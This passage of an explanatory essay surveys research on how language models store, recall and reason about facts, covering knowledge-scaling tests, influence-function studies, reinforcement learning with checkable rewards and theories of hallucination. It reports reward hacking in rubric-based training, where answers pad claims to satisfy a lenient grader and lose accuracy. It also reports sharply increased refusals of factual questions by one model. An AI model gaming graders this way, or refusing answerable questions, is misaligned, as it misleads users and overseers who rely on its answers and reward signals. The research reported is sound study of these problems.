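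Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing them on six "landmark" models of increasing size. For instance, a question belongs to tier 3 if a model with about 7 billion parameters fails it and one with 32 billion answers it correctly. Tier 7 contains questions that all six landmarks failed. A second model grades the answers, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores, with no penalty for wrong answers.

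Li then compared the scores of 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and a straight line fitted to score against the logarithm of size had an R² of 0.91. Some models divide their parameters among many parts, called "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token, which suggests that facts are spread over all the experts.

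Part of this neat line comes from the design of the test. By definition, the smallest landmark, with 0.5 billion parameters, gets tier 1 right, and the one with a trillion gets tiers 1 to 5 right. If both missed every question above those tiers, their scores would differ by four-sevenths of the questions, or 57 points. Over a 2,000-fold difference in size, that is about 17 points for each tenfold increase, very close to what Li found. But the sorting did not guarantee that models from 19 developers would fall near the same line. Developers seem to have no easy way to make a model of a given size recall far more rare facts than rival models of that size.

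#### The Densing Law

Size matters much less for other abilities, because small models have improved so quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this improvement with what they call capability density:

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. An announcement from Tsinghua University, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for the period from February 2023 to April 2025.

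If recall of rare facts followed this law, a new model would match one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. Based on how strongly Li's scores depend on size, models of the same size would gain about 1.3 points a month, or 15 a year. Li tested this by comparing models of equal size among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

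Li repeated the calculation with scores that developers had published on four well-known tests:

| Test | Kind of question | Open models | Gain per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, much of it reasoning | 30 | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple-choice exam questions | 25 | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 30 | 0.6 points |
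| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

SimpleQA is useful here because Li did not design it, although ten models is a very small sample. But small models have clearly improved on MMLU, which Xiao and colleagues use as their test of knowledge. MMLU is multiple choice, though, so a model can sometimes reason its way to the right answer, and its subjects are much better known than a researcher with 40 citations.

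#### How well the result has held up

The first version of Li's paper became known for a different claim, that one can estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from the facts they recall. It estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not, and that at least 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Their corrections lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but they don't trust that figure either.

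Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes 89 faulty questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, which had made the rounding matter.

Sturb and LawrenceC found no measurable gain over time in any check they tried, including adjusting for each developer separately and removing the open landmark models. A small gain is still possible, because the upper end of Li's confidence interval is about 4 points a year, which would make a new model equivalent to one nearly twice its size from the year before. The data do rule out the Densing Law's rate, which amounts to more than a tenfold increase in effective size each year.

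Another problem is that Li's scoring treats a refusal as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it declined 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are closed, so the trend doesn't include them. But if newer open models have also become more cautious, the results could understate their progress in storing facts.

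### Can procedures be compressed when facts cannot?

Li uses information theory to explain why the two trends differ. A table of the 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another would be long, but the method children learn at school fits in a few lines and covers every case. A better training method might find such a shortcut for many kinds of problem. No such shortcut exists for the museum's opening year, so the model has to store all 9 bits.

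The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that changed how often a model uses its weights while keeping the number of weights fixed. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built models that pass their vectors through the same layers several times. They trained small looped and ordinary models on invented biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, showing each fact 1,000 times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so going through the layers four times instead of once did not let the models store more facts.

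The effect was large on arithmetic. The models had to work out nested expressions and give the remainder after dividing by 23, without writing any steps. For example, (5 × 7) + 20 is 55, so the answer is 9. A model with three layers got 11% of the longest expressions right. Running the same three layers four times raised this to 92%. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers, which have about four times as many weights, got 35%.

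Zhu and colleagues used tiny models and artificial tasks, but they controlled everything else, which no comparison of commercial models can do. The experiment also suggests why a small model can become good at mathematics. Using the same weights again helps with a calculation because a multiplication rule is useful at every step, but it can't produce a date that isn't stored in the weights.

However, the theory explains less about today's models than Li suggests. Even if every answer in Li's test carried 50 bits, all 1,400 would total 70,000 bits, which would fit in 35,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The smallest open model in the comparison has 135 million parameters, so it has plenty of room for these answers and would probably learn them if trained on them often enough. It lacks them because its training text rarely stated them and training favored more common material.

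So the flat trend may partly reflect developers' choices. They have strong reasons to improve mathematics and programming, and perhaps little reason to repeat the founding years of obscure museums in training until a small model stores them. Facts can also be compressed somewhat. In the invented biographies, a person's employer determines the city where they work, so a model doesn't need to store the city separately for each person, and real facts have many such connections.

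The Densing Law also does not prove that procedures have been compressed. Sturb and LawrenceC suspect that small models may have improved because developers now use far more computing power to train them. If so, the extra training has still improved reasoning a lot but recall of rare facts only a little. Closed models' rising scores on AA-Omniscience do not contradict this, because nobody outside the companies knows how much larger the newer models are.

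### The facts that specialists know

Li's results also show that fame helps models recall a thing's name more than its founding year. For things with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions asking for the name, but only 47% of those asking for the founding year. For obscure things, with pages in one to five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. This may be because thousands of documents name a famous bridge, but very few give the year it opened.

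The kind of institution matters too. Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 percentage points more often than Wikipedia coverage would predict, but knew those of museums 10 points less often and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Li's explanation is that towns appear mostly in text about weather, sport or transport, which doesn't mention when they were founded. This is plausible, but Li did not count the training documents that state each fact.

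The questions about computer scientists come closest to what an expert knows about a field. Each asks for a researcher's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author, and invites the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. Full credit requires both parts. Li averaged the results over 140 models:

| Citations to the researcher's work | Researchers | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
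| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

A specialist would do much better in their own subfield. They have met the researchers listed in the first two rows, reviewed their papers or hired their students. Many current debates involve researchers with a few hundred citations, and a model that can't identify what these researchers work on is unlikely to describe the debates well from its weights alone.

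Citations and the h-index, a related measure, explain only about a third of the differences in researchers' recognition rates. Tri Dao, who created FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up transformers, had about 3,000 citations in Li's data and a recognition rate of 100%. Dan Suciu, a prominent database researcher, had 24,000 citations and a rate of 18%. Li found that researchers with a very popular software tool or their own Wikipedia page had high recognition rates regardless of citations, presumably because tutorials, manuals and blog posts repeat their names. Experts instead rely largely on papers and colleagues to learn who matters.

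Common names lower the rates as well, and some of the citation counts belong to a different person with the same name. The averages also include many small models, so they understate how well the best models do. On tier 6, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, while the largest open model scored 17%, or 46% when it reasoned before answering. The best models scored only 22% to 28% on tier 7, where half of the original questions are about researchers whose median citation count is 325.

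## How models learn to reason, and why mathematics and code came first

A model can apply one procedure to many cases, but it has to store each fact, such as a founding year, separately. Two experiments looked for this difference, one by tracing answers back to training documents and the other by deleting part of a model's weights. Both found a difference, although arithmetic behaved more like recalling facts than one might expect.

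A model can learn a procedure from documents and still be unreliable at it. Much of the improvement in mathematics and code came from a later kind of training, in which a program checks the model's answers. This training works best in subjects where answers are easy to check.

### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions, then ranked 5 million of its training documents by their influence on each answer. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and simple equations, all types of problem that the model got right at least 80% of the time. Each model got half of the factual questions right.

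The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to retrain the model without it and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Retraining 5 million times is impractical, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the result using influence functions. The method calculates which small change to the weights would make an answer more probable, and how training on a document changes the weights. The document's influence on the answer is positive if the two changes point in the same direction and negative if they point in opposite directions. A correction accounts for the rest of the training text, which holds some weights in place more firmly than others.

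These are only estimates, but a test on a smaller training set supported them. When Ruis and colleagues removed the documents that the method ranked highest and retrained a model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time. For the larger model, it appeared 30% of the time, probably because the questions were more obscure. One of them, which the model got right, was when the Beinecke Library opened. For the reasoning questions, the answer appeared twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

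For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample, outside the top 500, that gave the result of one of the steps. The models had been trained on these results but apparently made little use of them.

Text that showed how to do the task did influence the reasoning answers. The slope of a line through two points is (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁), so the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of 6/2, or 3. One influential document was JavaScript code that calculates the slope for any two points, and another was a multiple-choice question with the formula as its answer. Documents that gave the procedure appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

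A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. The same was true, less strongly, of other reasoning tasks, but not of most factual questions. One would expect this if a page about slopes is useful for every line, while a page about the Beinecke Library is useless for dating any other library. Some of the correlation came from how the steps were formatted, but the correlation mostly disappeared for questions that looked similar and required no reasoning.

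Code was especially influential. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance. They were also common at the bottom, among documents that made the right answer less likely, so more code isn't necessarily better.

The experiment's main weakness is that 5 million documents are only a small sample of the models' training data, so the answers might have come from rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because sums with small numbers are common. A more serious limitation for the experts' complaint is that the tasks were school mathematics, and a model might handle a legal argument or a diagnosis quite differently.

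### Deleting the weights that few passages need

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memory from reasoning by editing the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. Their method depends on how much small changes to the weights affect the model's prediction error. The error has high curvature in directions where changing the weights makes it rise steeply, and is flat in directions where it barely changes.

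When the error is averaged over a large amount of text, it rises steeply along weight directions that many passages depend on and stays nearly flat along those that only one passage depends on. Suppose that one change to the weights damages something like grammar and raises the error by 0.1 on every passage. Another raises the error by 5, but only on one passage in a million, which the model has memorized. The second change severely damages the model's predictions on that passage, but it raises the average error by only 0.000005, compared with 0.1 for the first.

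Merullo and colleagues measured average curvature on about 20 million tokens. They then removed the flattest directions from feed-forward weights in three of the model's layers and tested it again:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book factual questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
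| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model lost almost all of its ability to recite but could still follow a logical argument almost as well as before. Its performance on factual questions fell in between. It remained good at finding an answer in a page it was given but became worse at answering from its weights alone. Accuracy dropped most on rare facts. It fell by 78% on questions about who runs which company but hardly changed on questions about the largest city in each country.

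Surprisingly, mathematics suffered more than factual recall. For example, in one test problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps but gave the sum as 220.

So the edited model could still work out what to multiply and what to add, but it could no longer add reliably. A single word problem can involve both memory and reasoning, so the divide between them is not simply a divide between facts and mathematics. A model that can run a program can avoid this weakness by leaving the addition to the computer.

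It is less clear why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorised many sums, as children memorise multiplication tables. Or it may have precise machinery for calculation that most text never uses, which would look flat on average even though it isn't memorisation. Ruis and colleagues' results slightly favour the second explanation, because documents that contained the result of a step had little influence. But Ruis and colleagues studied different models and easier sums, and Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause.

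I would also not read too much into the figures for logic. <br>

The scores count only final answers, and on a test with two possible answers, a model that guesses gets about half the questions right. In one example, the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not True and False", which the original model had got wrong. But it reached that answer through a false step, in which it claimed that "False or not True" is true.

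### Training on answers that a program can check

Pretraining can teach a model a procedure without teaching it to follow that procedure reliably. To improve reliability, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the task is to solve 17*x* + 46 = 403. The model writes several attempts, say eight, which differ because the choice of tokens is partly random. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, 21, and gives a reward *r* of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

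The program then scores each attempt against the rest of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula that a common version of the method uses. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the correct attempts become more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. It then repeats this with many other problems.

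Nobody has to write out a solution or mark the steps. If checking a result by substitution tends to lead to right answers, training reinforces that habit. This also means that an attempt can earn the full reward with a bad argument. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper from 2026, 

examines this problem. One of its tests gives a second model only the written reasoning and asks it to work out the answer. The paper concludes that rewarding final answers is not enough to ensure that the reasoning can be checked, or that it had much effect on the answer.

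The method also needs some attempts to succeed. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Why mathematics and code are cheap to check

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several signals that a computer can produce by itself, including whether an answer is correct, how many tests a program passes and whether a proof is valid. Once set up, each takes little human effort, so a developer can check millions of attempts. Except for formal proofs, the checks aren't perfect. A program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

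Good doctors may disagree about whether an 84-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and frequent falls should take a blood thinner, because the drug makes a stroke less likely and a serious bleed more likely. The outcome may take years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. A question about why a medieval town lost its wool trade is also hard to mark. A checker with one stored answer would reject a well-supported alternative, and the records that could settle it may not exist. *SARL* (2026), a paper on training without answer keys, calls training's dependence on objective answers a bottleneck.

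Rewarding correct answers helps less with simple facts, even though a program can easily check the museum's opening year if it has the correct date. Rewarding a correct solution to one equation strengthens steps that also solve other equations, whereas rewarding "1974" mostly strengthens one date for one museum, and only if the model produces that date in some of its attempts.

### What a checker adds when the model is used

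A checker is useful after training too. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct solution is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step therefore fails nearly half of these problems.

If the model makes three independent attempts and a perfect checker picks out any correct one, the only way to fail is to get all three wrong:

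1 − (1 − 0.55)³ ≈ 0.91

A checker that can pick out a correct answer from three attempts raises the success rate from 55% to about 91% without any change to the model. A historian who receives three different explanations has no such checker. If the historian picks one at random, the chance that it is correct stays at 55%, and the historian may not be able to tell afterwards whether it was.

Real problems don't follow this arithmetic exactly. A model may notice and correct a mistake, which makes long solutions more reliable than calculated. It may also repeat the same misunderstanding in all three attempts, so the extra attempts add little. But better training and more attempts can be combined to improve the chance of success. If training raised the accuracy of each step from 98% to 99.5%, a single attempt would succeed about 86% of the time.

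### Does this training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at using what it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail at pass@1, but it has a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 independent attempts.

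The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

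A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by luck. To check how much this affected the result, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, so luck explains little of the result there.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that the change can be small. They let an untrained model write solutions to 120 competition problems, and replaced its next token with the trained model's choice only where the two models preferred different tokens. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the share of correct first attempts from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the untrained model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, raised the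 share to 13.2% by itself.

Changing 4% of the tokens alters more than those tokens, because each new one affects everything the untrained model writes afterwards. The solutions also became nearly twice as long. Similarly, a chess player who received advice on only two moves in each game might play much better if the advice came at the right moments.

Other experiments found new abilities. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues) reports that much longer training uncovered strategies that the original models did not reach even with extensive sampling. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations.

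Further training with rewards did not increase the number of these problems that a model could solve in 128 attempts. But when the rewards came from slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, the model also began to solve more problems with 15 to 20, which it had almost never solved before. Training on problems that were far too hard didn't have this effect. The models had only 100 million parameters, so the exact boundaries may not carry over to larger ones, but the pattern fits the formula for advantages, under which a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails.

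Cai and colleagues found a way to use the second kind. In each of three rounds, they showed a model worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, then resumed training with rewards. On average, the resulting models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems in 256 attempts than the original models, while ordinary training with rewards lowered the figure by 0.5 points. Some of the gain came from the teacher that supplied the solutions. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

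The distinction between new and improved abilities may matter less than the debate suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new chains of reasoning by making the individual steps more reliable. In the 30-step example, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. At 98%, it succeeds more than half the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but its ability to solve the whole problem is, for practical purposes, new. Pretraining may limit models in other ways, but the open problems that AI systems resolved in 2026 show that it does not limit them to solutions people have already found.

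### Rewards for factual recall

If answer keys are available, developers can use the same training for facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They rewarded it for correct closed-book answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, then tested it on different questions:

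| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA (difficult short factual questions) | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The large gain on TriviaQA shows that the model had stored facts it was failing to produce. The gain on SimpleQA is too small to distinguish from chance, probably because a model of this size never stored most of the answers, and a reward can't reinforce an answer that never appears. This kind of training can improve a model's access to the facts it has stored, but it does little to increase how many it can store.

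The thinking didn't improve in any obvious way either. In many cases where only the trained model was right, it gave the correct answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt point out that thinking need not look like a logical argument when its purpose is to help the model recall a fact.

### Rubrics for questions without a single answer

For questions that no answer key can settle, researchers have tried replacing the single check with a list of criteria, or rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. Another model then graded each attempt. In one version of the method, the reward is

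*r* = (total weight of the criteria that the answer meets) / (total weight of all the criteria)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a pitfall counts for 0.9. A rubric for the mechanic poisoned by pesticide might have two essential criteria, recognising the poisoning and giving atropine. It could list giving pralidoxime as important, removing contaminated clothing as optional, and treating the man for asthma as a pitfall. The weights add up to 3.9. An answer that met every criterion except pralidoxime would score 3.2/3.9, or about 0.82, whereas a checker that required the complete treatment would give it zero.

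The version that worked best gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. In one comparison, a model trained on plain marks out of ten scored 23.9%, and one trained with rubrics written by doctors scored 34.8%. Training with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers gave a similar score, 35.9%, but when the rubrics were written without those answers, the score was 32.0%. Expert knowledge therefore helped about as much when experts supplied the reference answers as when they wrote the rubrics.

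The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers both during training and in the main evaluation. This is a problem because GPT-4o-mini is a lenient grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, Scale AI, compared its decisions with those of three stronger models. Early in medical training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. A typical mistake was to give credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, such as accepting atropine alone when the criterion required both atropine and pralidoxime.

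A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer of these mistakes, but the trained model's answers still became less accurate and worse overall. When the three stronger models judged the medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

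These judges were language models rather than doctors, and the model in training had only about 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't establish that commercial models have the same fault. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes more encouraging results, including some from rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics and from training that combines rubrics with automatic checks.

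Still, Mahmoud and colleagues identify a plausible cause that a larger model would not remove. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a relevant fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every false statement it might make. As training went on, the answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

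## Recalling a fact, guessing it, or declining to answer

Suppose someone asks a model that has no tools or documents when a small local museum opened, and it answers 1968 instead of 1974. The model may never have learned the year in training, or it may have learned the year but failed to recall it in response to this question. In both cases it could have said that it didn't know, but it guessed instead.

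The person asking sees the same wrong year in each case, but the remedies differ. More training documents about museums would help if the model never learned the fact, but might do nothing if the model has stored it and fails to recall it. A model that declined whenever it was unsure would give far fewer wrong years, even if it could recall no more correct ones than before.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot reach

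*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To find out whether a model has stored a fact, researchers give it the Wikipedia text that comes just before the answer, typically about 100 words. The model has two tasks, continuing the text and answering a question placed at the end of it, and makes eight attempts at each. The fact counts as stored if, on either task, more than half of the attempts that can be marked right or wrong are right. Thinking is turned off because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

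Recalling the fact is harder. The model gets four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two ask, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model has to get more than half of its attempts right on each question.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of them, and with thinking they still failed on 11–12%. The difference between storing and recalling was largest for rare facts, which here means facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

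| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain from thinking | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

*The last row adds the two rows above it.*

The direction of the question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, but 74% when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder as multiple choice, so the models could recognise an answer such as "Oasis" in a list even when they could not produce it. Thinking reduced the gap in recall from 9 points to 2.

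The test for recall is stricter than the test for storage, which exaggerates the gap between the two results. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any task or question, independently of the others, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to recall only 66% (0.9⁴). In practice, a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly, so the distortion is smaller than in this example. The difference in strictness also can't explain why models recall rare facts so much less often than popular ones when they store both at nearly the same rate.

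*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines the probabilities that a model computes as it answers. A model might give the correct year, 1974, a probability of 40%, but give 1968 a probability of 45% and answer 1968. The paper finds that in 16% to 47% of hallucinations by models trained to follow instructions, the model had given the right answer substantial probability. This share rose with model size.

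#### Is capacity still the limit?

These results seem to conflict with Li's finding that recall of rare facts depends mainly on a model's size. Calderon and colleagues also find that size matters, but mostly for how many facts a model stores. Missing facts are still a large part of the problem for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while stored facts that the models could not recall accounted for a growing share of the errors as size increased.

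The largest models have probably stored nearly all the facts in Wikipedia, since developers are likely to give it a prominent place in their training text. But specialists often ask about people and findings that have no Wikipedia page. Even the best models failed most of Li's hardest questions, many of which were about little-cited researchers, and they may never have stored many of the answers they missed.

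But Li's scores also understate what models have stored. The largest open model did much better on the second-hardest group of questions when it could reason before answering, so it had stored some of the knowledge it seemed to lack.

### How thinking helps a model to recall

Thinking helps a model recall a fact such as a museum's opening year, even though, unlike an equation, the question has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* identifies two mechanisms. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts makes the right answer more likely to follow.

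To isolate the effect of the extra computation, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult short questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates.

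To test whether training had simply made the model better at answering in its thinking mode, regardless of the text, the researchers also tried the sentence once in the same mode. The model did consistently worse than with the repeated version, which suggests that length caused the improvement. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

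The model averaged 27.9% and 56.9% on the two tests with its ordinary thinking, so most of the improvement on a single attempt seems to come from extra computation. The content of the thinking matters more when the model gets up to 100 attempts and needs only one correct answer, and filler never matched real thinking in that case.

To isolate the effect of the content, the researchers extracted the facts the model had written while thinking. They removed anything that restated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. The list helped considerably more than filler of similar length. In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra, but with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

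The weakness of recalling a fact this way is that the model writes the supporting facts itself, and some of them are false. The researchers had the same model check each supporting fact separately, this time with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

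Much of that difference comes from the questions, since models state more false facts and give more wrong answers when a question is obscure. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took repeated attempts at the same question and plotted the success rate of attempts with a false fact against that of attempts without one. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so false facts still do harm, but much less than in the pooled figures. Choosing only attempts whose facts were all true would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

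### Why a model trained on true text still guesses

OpenAI's September 2025 preprint on hallucination opens with a question about the birthday of its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

False statements in the training text can't explain three different dates. Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model would produce such errors even if every training document were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

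Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. Removing a random statement then has a 20% chance of removing the only mention of that person's birthday. So a new statement from the same source also has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday the text doesn't contain. This is Alan Turing's estimate of what a sample has missed, which equals the share of the sample that appears exactly once.

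Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its source, which includes stating birthdays about as often as the source does. In about 20% of those cases, the model has nothing to go on. A birthday follows no pattern, so any date it picks is wrong 364 times out of 365:

20% × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

The model should therefore get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong. Adding honest statements of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem, because the model would learn to output "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the text and would still give dates the rest of the time.

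The exact result contains some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* = 0.2, *E* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, the guaranteed minimum is 18%, less δ. For the capitals of countries, which all appear many times, *s* is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. Models rarely get these wrong.

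The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated, roughly, if its probabilities match actual frequencies, just as it rains on 30% of the days for which a good forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain. Here, δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates as fairly likely and the total probability of those same statements in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the model gave these statements too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would reduce its prediction error, and training would push the weights in that direction.

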